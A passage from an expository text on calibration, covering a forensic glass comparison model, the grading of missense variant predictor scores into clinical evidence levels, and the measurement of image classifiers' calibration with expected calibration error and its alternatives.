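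Vergeer's system compares glass with a two-level model, which uses normal distributions to describe how objects differ from one another and how repeated measurements of one object differ. The usual way to fit such a model is to choose the parameters that make the measurements most probable. Because the measurements are not quite normally distributed, this produces poorly calibrated LRs. Vergeer instead trains the model as a neural network, adjusting its parameters step by step to minimise Cllr. The measurement variability of a new piece of glass is uncertain, so the system then averages over 2,000 plausible values. This Bayesian step mainly makes very small LRs less extreme when the fragments come from the same object.

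The data were measurements of 18 elements in 1,053 glass panels from the institute's casework. Vergeer divided the panels at random into three equal sets for training, model selection and testing, and repeated this 21 times.

| System | Average Cllr |
|---|---|
| Earlier two-level model without a separate calibration stage | 0.15 |
| Vergeer's neural two-level model | 0.034 |
| The institute's existing model with a separate calibration stage | 0.022 |

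The figure of 0.15 comes from a different collection, glass from German police casework, so the data may account for part of that improvement. The comparison with the existing model uses the same panels, and in that comparison a separate calibration stage still does better.

The run that ranked in the middle during model selection had a Cllr of 0.0225 on the test set. Miscalibration accounted for about 0.007 of this, or 30%, compared with about 70% for the earlier model. Some of the 0.007 may be due to PAV's overfitting, since each test set contained only 351 same-source pairs. A plot of the LRs after PAV showed good calibration over most of the scale, but the largest LRs were far too high because of a few different-source pairs, so at prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 or lower, a user would have done better to ignore the system. A court could not have learned this from the Cllr or from a description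 of the model and the data.

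## Genetic variant predictors: turning a classifier's score into a grade of evidence

Forensic scientists usually calibrate a system for one laboratory or one case, but geneticists have calibrated prediction software once for all disease genes, so that any clinical laboratory can look up how strong the evidence from a given score is. The software predicts the effects of missense variants, changes in DNA that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Some are pathogenic, meaning that they cause disease, and others are benign. In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) point out that about 90% of the missense variants in the public database ClinVar are still of uncertain significance, so doctors cannot use them to guide treatment. Here H1 is that a variant is pathogenic and H2 that it is benign.

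### Four grades of evidence

In 2015, American professional bodies for medical genetics and molecular pathology published guidelines for combining evidence about a variant, such as how common it is, whether it is inherited along with the disease, and what score a predictor gives it. The guidelines grade each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and list which combinations are enough for a conclusion. For example, they classify a variant with one strong and one moderate piece of evidence as "likely pathogenic", which means more than 90% certainty that it causes disease.

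Although the committee did not have Bayes' rule in mind, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that most of its rules fit a system of LRs. They assumed that the pieces of evidence are independent, so that their LRs multiply. They also noticed that under the rules, two pieces of one grade tend to count as much as one piece of the grade above. For instance, three moderate pieces make a variant likely pathogenic, and so do one strong piece and one moderate piece. The LR for each grade must then be the square of the LR for the grade below. If very strong evidence has an LR of c, strong evidence has an LR of c^(1/2), moderate evidence c^(1/4) and supporting evidence c^(1/8).

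The value of c depends on the prior. Tavtigian and colleagues used a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then takes a combined LR of 81. One strong and one moderate piece together have an LR of c^(1/2) × c^(1/4), so

c^(3/4) = 81, and c = 81^(4/3) ≈ 350.

They chose 0.10 because a laboratory that tests a panel of relevant genes might find about ten variants, one of which is the cause. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the share of pathogenic variants among rare missense variants in disease genes in the general population. Their estimate of 4.41% raises the LR needed for every grade.

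| Grade | Points | LR at a prior of 0.10 | LR at a prior of 0.0441 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 | 5.79 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 |

The points are a logarithmic version of the same scale, so laboratories can add them up. In Turing's units, one point is about 3.2 decibans at a prior of 0.10. Evidence that a variant is benign has the reciprocal LRs and negative points.

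An LR of 20 is therefore strong evidence in the third column but only moderate in the fourth. Both scales are in use. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, which presents a newer predictor, still uses a prior of 0.10 and an LR of 350, so its threshold for "strong" evidence is lower than Pejaver and colleagues'. The lower prior, 4.41%, also fits the guidelines less well, because they classify a variant without any evidence as uncertain, which in Tavtigian and colleagues' model means a probability between 10% and 90%.

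Two of the 18 combinations in the guidelines do not fit the model. Two strong pieces of evidence are enough for "pathogenic", which should mean a probability of at least 99%, but at a prior of 0.10 they give only 97.5%. One very strong and one moderate piece give 99.4% but count only as "likely pathogenic".

### From a score to a grade

Under the 2015 guidelines, predictors could provide only supporting evidence, and only if several agreed. Pejaver and colleagues calculated how strong the evidence from 13 predictors' scores actually is.

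1. They collected 11,834 rare variants from 1,914 genes that ClinVar listed in December 2019 as pathogenic, benign or likely to be one or the other.
2. For each score, they widened a window around it until it held at least 100 of these labelled variants and at least 3% of a large set of unlabelled variants from the general population.
3. They counted the pathogenic and benign variants in the window and reweighted the benign ones to match the prior of 4.41%. This gave a local posterior probability. Dividing its odds by the prior odds gives the local LR.
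4. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled data sets to find a one-sided 95% confidence bound.
5. They started each grade at the lowest score from which the bound stays at or above the required LR for all higher scores. For benign evidence they did the reverse.

Suppose the collection contains 4,000 pathogenic and 8,000 benign variants, and the window around a score of 0.7 holds 60 pathogenic and 40 benign ones. The local LR is (60/4,000)/(40/8,000), or 3, and the local posterior probability is 12%. Supporting evidence requires an LR of at least 2.41. The estimate is above that threshold, but with so few variants in the window its lower bound is only about 2.1, so the score gets no grade.

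The grades are also cautious because a laboratory treats each one as the minimum LR it covers. A score with an LR of 30, for example, counts as moderate evidence, which is treated as an LR of 5.79. The actual LR should therefore usually be higher than the stated one, so the system is deliberately miscalibrated toward understating the evidence.

### Local LRs and threshold LRs

A simpler method is to choose a threshold and calculate one LR for all the scores above it. The made-up example below, with 1,000 pathogenic and 1,000 benign variants in total, shows the problem with this method.

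| Score | Pathogenic | Benign | Local LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| All above 0.6 | 850 | 120 | 7.1 |

The LR for "score above 0.6" is 7.1, which is moderate evidence. This LR is correct if the laboratory knows only that the score is above 0.6. But the laboratory knows the exact score, and a score of 0.65 is no evidence, while 0.95 is strong evidence. The LR of 7.1 is an average over all scores above 0.6, and the highest scores raise it.

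Thresholds in clinical use had this fault. Developers of the older predictor CADD recommended treating scores of 20 or more as a sign of pathogenicity, but Pejaver and colleagues found that the local LR at 20 is 0.157, which is moderate evidence that the variant is benign. At the recommended threshold for SIFT, another widely used predictor, the local LR was 0.048. PolyPhen-2 had the highest of the three, 1.99, which was still too low to count as supporting evidence. Requiring two or all three predictors to reach their thresholds did not help.

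Whole-range LRs are still in use. For the breast cancer gene BRCA1, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* calculates an LR of about 7 for all AlphaMissense predictor scores of 0.75 or more, and about 1/7.5 for all scores of 0.65 or less. If these LRs were applied to single variants, an increase in score from 0.65 to 0.75 would raise the LR more than 50-fold. A local calibration would probably show much weaker evidence near both cutoffs.

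### Older and newer predictors

Four of the 13 predictors (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) reached strong evidence for pathogenicity at their highest scores. For REVEL, which combines the scores of other predictors, supporting evidence starts at a score of 0.644, moderate at 0.773 and strong at 0.932. Pejaver and colleagues checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar in 2020. The LR within each graded range was at least as strong as required, except in one predictor's moderate range, where it fell slightly short.

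*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* found that, among 300 people with rare diseases, the median number of rare variants with strong evidence for pathogenicity was one per person. Some geneticists had worried that the recommendations would lead laboratories to find strong evidence in too many variants.

No predictor reached very strong evidence for pathogenicity, which may be due to the data as much as to the predictors. In a collection with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, a window of 100 variants must contain no more than two benign ones to reach an LR of 33.5, and no window of that size can establish an LR of 1,124. Resampling cannot fix this, because if a window contains no benign variants, neither do its resampled copies, and the confidence bound does not reflect the uncertainty.

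Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to newer predictors, including AlphaMissense and ESM1b, in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*. AlphaMissense was trained on protein structures and variants seen in the population, and ESM1b is a language model trained on protein sequences. The table compares them with two older predictors. For ESM1b, lower scores mean more harmful variants.

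| Predictor | Developers' threshold | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADD | 20 | 25.3 | 28.1 | not reached |
| PolyPhen-2 | 0.902 | 0.978 | 0.999 | not reached |
| AlphaMissense | 0.564 | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.990 |
| ESM1b | −7.5 | −10.7 | −12.2 | −24.0 |

All of these developers' thresholds are too lenient. AlphaMissense's developers described 32% of all possible missense variants as "likely pathogenic", but a score just above their threshold of 0.564 does not amount to supporting evidence. Bergquist and colleagues conclude that the newer predictors are at best modestly better than the four recommended earlier. The ESM1b threshold of −24.0 is untested because none of the variants from 2020 scored that low.

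Bergquist and colleagues declined to recommend a fourth new predictor, EVE, although it seemed to reach moderate evidence. It had no scores for about half of the benign variants, and the genes it left out had an unusual ratio of pathogenic to benign variants.

Pejaver and colleagues advise laboratories to choose one calibrated predictor before seeing any scores, rather than use whichever gives the strongest evidence for a particular variant. The highest of several noisy LRs is too high on average, even if each predictor is calibrated. Pejaver and colleagues also limit how much a predictor can add to evidence that a variant lies in a critical part of the protein. The predictor's score may already reflect that location, in which case multiplying the two LRs would count the same fact twice.

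### Circular test data

A predictor's scores for the variants it was trained on are a poor guide to its scores for new ones, so Pejaver and colleagues removed every training variant they could identify. For predictors that combine others, such as REVEL, they also removed the component predictors' training variants where these were available.

The labels can be circular even when the variants are new. Suppose 100 variants each have five points of other evidence, one short of the six needed for "likely pathogenic", and a useless predictor gives half of them a high score at random. Laboratories that count the score as supporting evidence label those 50 variants likely pathogenic and leave the other 50 uncertain. A later calibration study that excludes uncertain variants will include 50 pathogenic variants with high scores and none with low scores, so the predictor will seem excellent.

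The problem may be growing. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* notes that the 2022 recommendations may have given predictors more influence on recent labels. Chen and colleagues avoided the circularity by using a public repository in which expert panels record every piece of evidence they used. They removed the predictors' contribution, reclassified the variants on the remaining evidence and compared the result with the REVEL scores. In 16 genes with enough variants, REVEL's calibrated evidence agreed with the new classification for 83% to 100% of variants. However, variants that experts can classify without a predictor may also be the easier ones.

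Laboratory experiments that measure the effects of thousands of variants offer another independent test of predictors, but they do not always measure the function that matters for the disease, as *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* warns. *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* compares predictors' performance on such experiments with their performance on clinical labels. Predictors trained on clinical labels mostly did better on those labels than the experiments would suggest, which is a sign of circularity. AlphaMissense showed little of this.

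A subtler kind of circularity arises when a predictor learns which genes tend to have pathogenic variants. Suppose ClinVar contains 90 pathogenic and 10 benign variants in gene A, and 10 pathogenic and 90 benign ones in gene B. A predictor gives every variant in gene A a score of 0.9 and every variant in gene B 0.1. Across both genes, a score of 0.9 has an LR of 9. Within gene A its LR is 1, because pathogenic and benign variants get the same score. A laboratory already knows which gene the patient's variant is in, so the score adds no information.

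Real predictors show signs of this. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* tested the older predictor FATHMM, whose correlation with the correct labels was 0.327 on genes whose variants all had the same label but only 0.183 on genes with both labels. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) reports a similar effect for recent large models, whose measured accuracy is raised by differences in the share of pathogenic variants between parts of the genome.

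### The same score in different genes

Even without circularity, a predictor can be calibrated across the genome overall but miscalibrated in most individual genes. The same concern applies to the fingerprint system tested by Hannig and Iyer, because pooling marks that have few minutiae with marks that have many could hide opposite errors.

*Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) checked REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 genes. Only about 10% of the score ranges in individual genes had enough labelled variants to test. In about 70% of those, the predictors made more errors than the genome-wide grade allows. Some of the excess could be due to chance, and genes with many labelled variants may not be typical. Still, about 22% of the uncertain variants in the genes studied fell in such ranges.

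*REVELations*, a conference abstract by Pew, Boyle and colleagues, traced a disagreement between predictors to FATHMM, which REVEL and BayesDel both rely on heavily. In BRCA1, REVEL and BayesDel classified on average 11.5% of all possible missense variants as benign, compared with 78.4% for other predictors. In MSH2, a gene linked to bowel cancer, the figures were 1.9% and 33.6%. FATHMM predicted that 65% of the variants in BRCA1 and 94% of those in MSH2 were pathogenic. In two other cancer genes, ATM and CHEK2, it predicted that 12% and 22% were pathogenic, and the results from REVEL and BayesDel were much closer to those from the other predictors.

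The prior also varies between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated it for 648 genes at between almost 0% and 32%, with a median of 5%. Even a correct LR can therefore receive different grades in different genes. By the formula above, strong evidence requires an LR of about 11 in a gene with a prior of 20%, but about 93 in a gene with a prior of 1%.

### Finer groups and fewer variants

Calibrating each gene separately could correct this problem, but the estimates would be imprecise for most genes because they have few labelled variants. Suppose 8 of 10 pathogenic variants and 2 of 10 benign ones in a gene score above 0.8. The LR for this range is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 14, so the evidence could range from negligible to the upper part of moderate. Even if the genome-wide LR is wrong by a factor of two in this gene, it may still be the better estimate.

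Badonyi and Marsh (2025) nevertheless accept 10 pathogenic and 10 benign variants as the minimum for their program, *acmgscaler*. The program fits smooth curves to the pathogenic and benign scores instead of using a window, then divides one curve by the other, which makes better use of sparse data. It then forces the LR to rise steadily with the score. To test the minimum, they took 187 genes with more variants, repeatedly calibrated two predictors on 10 of each kind, and calculated LRs from the rest. In most genes, the evidence was at least as strong as the grade required.

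The result for very strong evidence is less secure, as Badonyi and Marsh warn. When they calibrated AlphaMissense in seven genes, it reached very strong evidence for pathogenicity in BRCA1, but not even strong evidence in MSH2. At their prior of 0.10, very strong evidence means an LR of 350. If half of all pathogenic variants score in that range, showing an LR of 350 directly would take about 2,100 benign variants, with none scoring in that range. The program's confidence limits do not reflect the shortage of benign variants, because they describe the median of 1,000 resampled estimates. More resampling would narrow them without any new variants.

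For each gene, Chen and colleagues simulated data sets with the same number of variants and similar scores, tried 11 calibration methods on them, and chose one with small errors and little exaggeration. Methods with few parameters, such as logistic regression, did best when there were few variants, and more flexible methods did better when there were more. They counted a calibration as successful if its average error was at most one point, which is a factor of 2.4 at the genome-wide prior. They succeeded for 132 genes with at least one of three predictors.

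In MSH2, REVEL provided evidence in the right direction for 93% of the labelled variants with gene-specific thresholds, compared with 53% with genome-wide thresholds. Across all genes, Chen and colleagues compared the LR in each graded range with the LR required for that grade. For REVEL, the gene-specific thresholds did better in 65 genes and worse in 26, with 10 ties. For AlphaMissense, they did better in 47 and worse in 34, a difference that could be chance. The comparison seems biased towards the gene-specific thresholds, because it used labelled variants from the same collection as the calibration.

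When gene-specific REVEL evidence replaced the predictor evidence that expert panels had used, the number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, out of 787. No variant switched between pathogenic and benign. The drop is only weak evidence of better calibration, because exaggerating every LR would have a similar effect.

For another 2,637 genes, Chen and colleagues grouped domains, the distinct structural units of a protein, instead of whole genes. They pooled domains from different genes if a predictor's scores for all possible variants were distributed similarly in each. Pooling them this way requires no labels. A typical group contained about 500 labelled variants. Grouping by domain also allows for differences within a gene. The protein made by COL12A1 has collagen domains, where REVEL scores tend to be high, and fibronectin domains, where they tend to be low, so the same score can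 correspond to different grades in the two.

Domain groups are a compromise, and gene-specific calibration of REVEL had the better balance of correct and false evidence in 86 of the 97 genes where both approaches were possible. When Chen and colleagues tested domain groups on variants that experts had classified without a predictor, the groups improved on the genome-wide thresholds in only 7 of 14 genes. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend gene-specific calibration wherever the data allow it. Only about 3% of disease genes have enough data, but these genes have a median of 565 uncertain missense variants each, compared with 28 for a typical disease gene.

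## Image classifiers: expected calibration error and its faults

Variant predictors produce scores on their own scales, but most neural networks that classify images output a probability for each class. A network that classifies chest X-rays might output 0.7 for a collapsed lung. Machine-learning researchers therefore test the calibration of probabilities rather than LRs, usually with expected calibration error. The underlying idea is the same, but this measure has faults that Cllr does not.

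### From class probabilities to LRs

A classifier's output mixes the evidence in the image with how common each class was in the training data. Dividing the output odds by the training odds separates the two:

LR = [p/(1 − p)] / training odds.

Suppose a developer trained a network on one X-ray with a collapsed lung (H1) for every nine without (H2). An output of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which is nine times the training odds of 1 to 9, so the LR is 9 in favour of a collapsed lung. The formula uses the odds in the training data after any images have been repeated. If the developer repeated the rare X-rays until both classes were equally common, an output of 0.5 means an LR of 1.

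The LR lets a clinic use its own prior without retraining the network. If one patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, the prior odds are 1 to 99. An LR of 9 then gives posterior odds of 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, applies the same idea to testing. The evaluator measures error rates within each class, then weights them by the class frequencies expected in use instead of those in the test set.

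Both steps assume that images of a given class look the same in both places and only the mix of classes differs. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 60% of X-rays of collapsed lungs and 2% of other X-rays at the training hospital, which is an LR of 30. If the figures at another hospital are 20% and 4%, the actual LR there is 5, and changing the prior will not correct the network's LR.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a set of Stanford X-rays, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, from another hospital system. For collapsed lungs, the area under the ROC curve of one network, DenseNet-121, fell from 0.935 to 0.810. A change in the proportion of patients with collapsed lungs cannot explain this, because the area depends only on how the outputs are distributed within each class. Heat maps showed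 that the network relied on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections and in all 8 of its confident false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had learned where collapsed lungs tend to occur in Stanford's patients, though they call the heat maps only suggestive.

Sometimes a developer has to correct both problems. In *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this for CLIP, a network that matches images to written descriptions. They first shifted CLIP's internal representations of the images, which drift when the images are of a new kind. They then estimated from unlabelled images which classes CLIP favoured and corrected the log-probabilities accordingly. Together, the two steps raised average accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points.

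### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

When there are many classes, researchers usually look only at the network's first choice. The probability the network gives that class is its confidence, which researchers compare with accuracy, the share of first choices that are right. Few images get exactly the same confidence, so researchers group images with similar confidence into bins, typically 10 to 20. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

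Expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. Suppose 40 images have an average confidence of 0.65 and the network gets 60% of them right, while another 60 have an average confidence of 0.95 and it gets 85% right. The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.08.

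### Temperature scaling, 2017 to 2026

Interest in the measure surged after a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. As *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises it, they found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than earlier ones, and proposed a simple remedy. A network's last layer computes a number z for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by a constant T:

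p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T).

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on images kept out of training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The classes keep the same ranking for every image, so accuracy does not change.

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T. If T is 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression without the intercept. The intercept is needed when the class odds change. Suppose a network trained on equally common classes is used in a clinic where the odds of H1 are 1 to 9. All its output odds for H1 are then nine times too high. An output of 0.5 should become 0.1, but temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5 whatever the temperature. Ferrer and Ramos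 (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, confirmed in simulations with ten classes that temperature scaling can neither correct nor reveal such an error.

Newer networks can be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several generations on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error of 0.094 because it was underconfident. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the miscalibration of neural networks as mostly overconfidence.

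The direction of miscalibration also depends on the test images. Hekler and colleagues found that unfamiliar images generally raise confidence relative to accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, this increased the older networks' calibration errors by 0.016 to 0.051. It reduced the newer networks' errors by 0.022 to 0.037 because it partly offset their underconfidence. Recalibrating on familiar images removes this benefit. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling increased the error of EVA, another newer network, by 0.034.

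Adapting a network to a new task can also worsen its calibration. On four altered versions of ImageNet, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.050 for CLIP without any adaptation. A method that adjusts CLIP during testing raised its accuracy from 57% to 63% but raised the calibration error to 0.285. Temperature scaling reduced that only to 0.141. CoOp learns the wording of the class descriptions from examples. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on classes outside those examples, CoOp raised the average calibration error across 11 data sets from 0.044 to 0.125 and lowered accuracy.

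In medicine, temperature scaling works well when the new images resemble those used to fit it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team in which the method cut expected calibration error by 85% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues fitted it at one hospital and tested it at another, with the following results before and after scaling.

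| Network and condition | Expected calibration error | Confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 | 0.049 → 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, fluid around the lung | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 | 0.182 → 0.187 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 | 0.057 → 0.057 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid around the lung | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.159 → 0.162 |

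Zhang and colleagues stress that confidence rose on wrong answers. This was inevitable because all four fitted temperatures were below 1, which in a yes-or-no decision raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. The Brier scores are a better guide, and none of them improved, though the changes are small enough to be chance. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the training labels counted uncertain findings as positive, while the test excluded uncertain cases. That could make all the outputs too high, which would need an intercept to correct.

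*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that calibration also assumes each image has one correct label. Suppose six out of ten doctors see a tumour in each of 100 similar scans, and the data set records the majority opinion. A network that gives every scan a 0.6 probability of tumour then looks badly underconfident, because the recorded answer is always "tumour". The paper proposes calibrating against the spread of the annotators' opinions.

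### Bins, cancellation and the top class

Several faults of expected calibration error come from the bins. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, show that the result varies considerably with the number and placement of the bins. They warn that an analyst can therefore fudge the result, deliberately or not, which is a particular worry if regulators rely on the metric.

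Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 images with a confidence of 0.81, of which the network gets 90 right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.89, of which it gets 80 right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the measure, although every confidence in it is off by 0.09.

Errors can also cancel between different kinds of input, as they did between genes. In *UniJev* (2026), a model that answers questions about images and text had an average confidence of 0.753, close to its accuracy of 0.792. But it was nearly always right about images when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, and right only 70% of the time about text when its confidence was above 0.95. Images and text with the same confidence share a bin however narrow the bins are, so the evaluator has to test each group separately.

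Expected calibration error uses only the top class's probability, so it misses errors in the other classes. Suppose a network outputs 0.6 for a harmless mole, 0.3 for a wart and 0.1 for skin cancer, and among such images the true shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. The confidence of 0.6 is correct, so expected calibration error is zero, but a doctor who relies on the output will underestimate the risk of cancer by a factor of three.

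*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes three definitions of calibration for such problems. Confidence calibration concerns only the top class. Class-wise calibration requires the stated probability of each class, taken alone, to be right. Joint calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right at once, and it is the strictest. To see why, suppose a network gives these two outputs equally often for four classes.

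| Stated probabilities | True shares |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 |

When the network gives the first class 0.4, that class is correct 40% of the time on average, and the probabilities for the other classes also match how often those classes are correct. The network is therefore calibrated class by class, even though both outputs are wrong.

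Expected calibration error is also measured on the probability scale, which can hide large errors in the LR. An output of 0.999 that should be 0.99 adds only 0.009 to the gap in its bin, but the odds are 999 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, so the LR is about ten times too high. Ferrer and Ramos found an extreme case in a set of voice comparisons. The system's expected calibration error was only 0.086, or 0.018 when computed from the confidence in the top class. But its logarithmic penalty was almost twice that of a system that always states the class frequencies, and recalibration removed 99.6% of that penalty.

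### Why a perfect classifier shows an error of 0.04

Like Cllr-cal, expected calibration error is above zero on a finite test set even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but for a different reason. The accuracy in each bin differs slightly from the confidence by chance, and these differences add up instead of cancelling because the measure takes their absolute values.

Suppose all the confidences are close to 0.8, and an evaluator divides 1,000 images into 15 bins of equal size, with about 67 images in each. The accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/67), or 0.049. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected calibration error is therefore about 0.04. With 100,000 images, each bin holds about 6,700, and the result is about 0.004. In general,

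bias ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B/N),

where p is the confidence, B the number of bins and N the number of images.

The bias makes comparisons between classifiers unfair. With the same 1,000 images and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.99 shows an error of about 0.01, so it appears four times better calibrated than the one with confidences near 0.8. More bins increase the bias, and with 100 bins the classifier with confidences near 0.8 shows an error of about 0.10. Fewer bins reduce the bias but let more real errors cancel, so expected calibration error can be too high or too low. Chance does not plausibly explain ConvNeXt's error of 0.094, because the bias would be below 0.01 even with only 25,000 test images.

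### Debiased, kernel and cumulative measures

Researchers have proposed about ten new measures of calibration a year since 2017. Lane counts 82 major ones. Some are for object detectors, which must locate objects as well as recognise them, and the rest belong to four families.

| Family | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point-based | Penalises each output separately, like the Brier score | Mixes calibration with discrimination |
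| Bin-based | Compares average confidence and accuracy in bins | Depends on the bins |
| Kernel or curve-based | Compares neighbouring outputs or fits a smooth curve | Depends on how much it smooths |
| Cumulative | Adds up the errors in order of confidence | Errors that alternate quickly cancel |

Debiased measures keep the bins but subtract the part due to chance. Let e be the error for one image, which is 1 minus the confidence if the answer is right and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. The squared gap in a bin with n images is

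(Σ eᵢ)²/n² = (Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ)/n²,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different images. The squares are positive even for a perfect classifier and cause the bias. The products average zero if the classifier is calibrated, because one image's luck says nothing about another's. Subtracting the squares therefore removes the bias, although the result can be slightly negative. Errors within a bin can still cancel.

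Some kernel measures use the same products without any bins. They average eᵢeⱼ over all pairs of images in the test set, giving more weight to pairs with similar confidences. The weight can be, for example, exp(−|cᵢ − cⱼ|/h), where c is the confidence and h sets the width. If the classifier is overconfident around 0.9, pairs of images in that region tend to have errors of the same sign, and the average is positive. In one version, the squared kernel calibration error, e is a list of errors for all classes, so the measure can also detect the skin cancer error above. The main drawback is computing time, since 100,000 images form five billion pairs. A faster version uses only neighbouring pairs in the data file, but its result depends on the order of the file.

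Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend cumulative measures, which require neither bins nor a width. The evaluator sorts the images by confidence and keeps a running total of the errors, divided by the number of images. A flat line on a plot of this total indicates good calibration, and the slope of any stretch shows the average error there. One measure is the total's greatest distance from zero, and another is the difference between its highest and lowest values.

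In the earlier example with 200 images in one bin, the running total rises to 0.045 after the first 100 images and then falls back to zero. The maximum of 0.045 shows the errors that cancel out in the bin's average. But if the classifier switched between overconfidence and underconfidence every 10 images instead of every 100, the maximum would be only 0.0045.

The cumulative measures are not zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier either, but their average size is known in advance. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the maximum averages about 1.25σ in large samples, where σ is the standard deviation of the final total and never exceeds 1/(2√N). For 1,000 images with confidences near 0.8, this average is 0.016. If the classifier were overconfident by 0.05 throughout, the maximum would rise to about 0.05, while expected calibration error with 15 bins would rise only from about 0.04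 to 0.06.

They also prove that binned measures have a noise floor. If an analyst uses extra data to narrow the bins for finer detail, and each bin still holds only 67 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.8 shows an error of 0.04 however large the test set becomes. For the same classifier, the cumulative measures fall towards zero as the test set grows.

Expected calibration error still has some use. Lane describes a study by Kängsepp and colleagues that used five million synthetic images to obtain nearly exact calibration errors, against which estimates could be compared. With 15 bins containing equal numbers of images, expected calibration error was among the best measures at estimating the error and second best at ranking recalibration methods.

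### Formal tests and the data they need

A formal test asks whether a calibrated classifier could plausibly have produced the observed errors. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, divides each squared gap by its expected variance and adds up the results:

Σ n_b (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² / [confidence_b (1 − confidence_b)].

With ten bins, a total above 15.5 usually counts as significant. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.80 but is right only 78% of the time, the error adds 2.5 to the total with 1,000 images and 250 with 100,000. The test will usually miss the error in the small set and always find it in the large one, although the error is equally unimportant in both. Lane therefore considers the test awkward for comparing real classifiers, none of which is perfectly calibrated.

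Newer tests build on the debiased and kernel measures. T-Cal calculates a debiased squared error with several different numbers of bins and rejects calibration if any result is significant. For squared kernel calibration error, researchers simulate the values expected from a calibrated classifier. Consistency resampling can do the same for expected calibration error, but according to Lane, such tests were unreliable in simulations with 250 samples and became less reliable as the number of classes increased.

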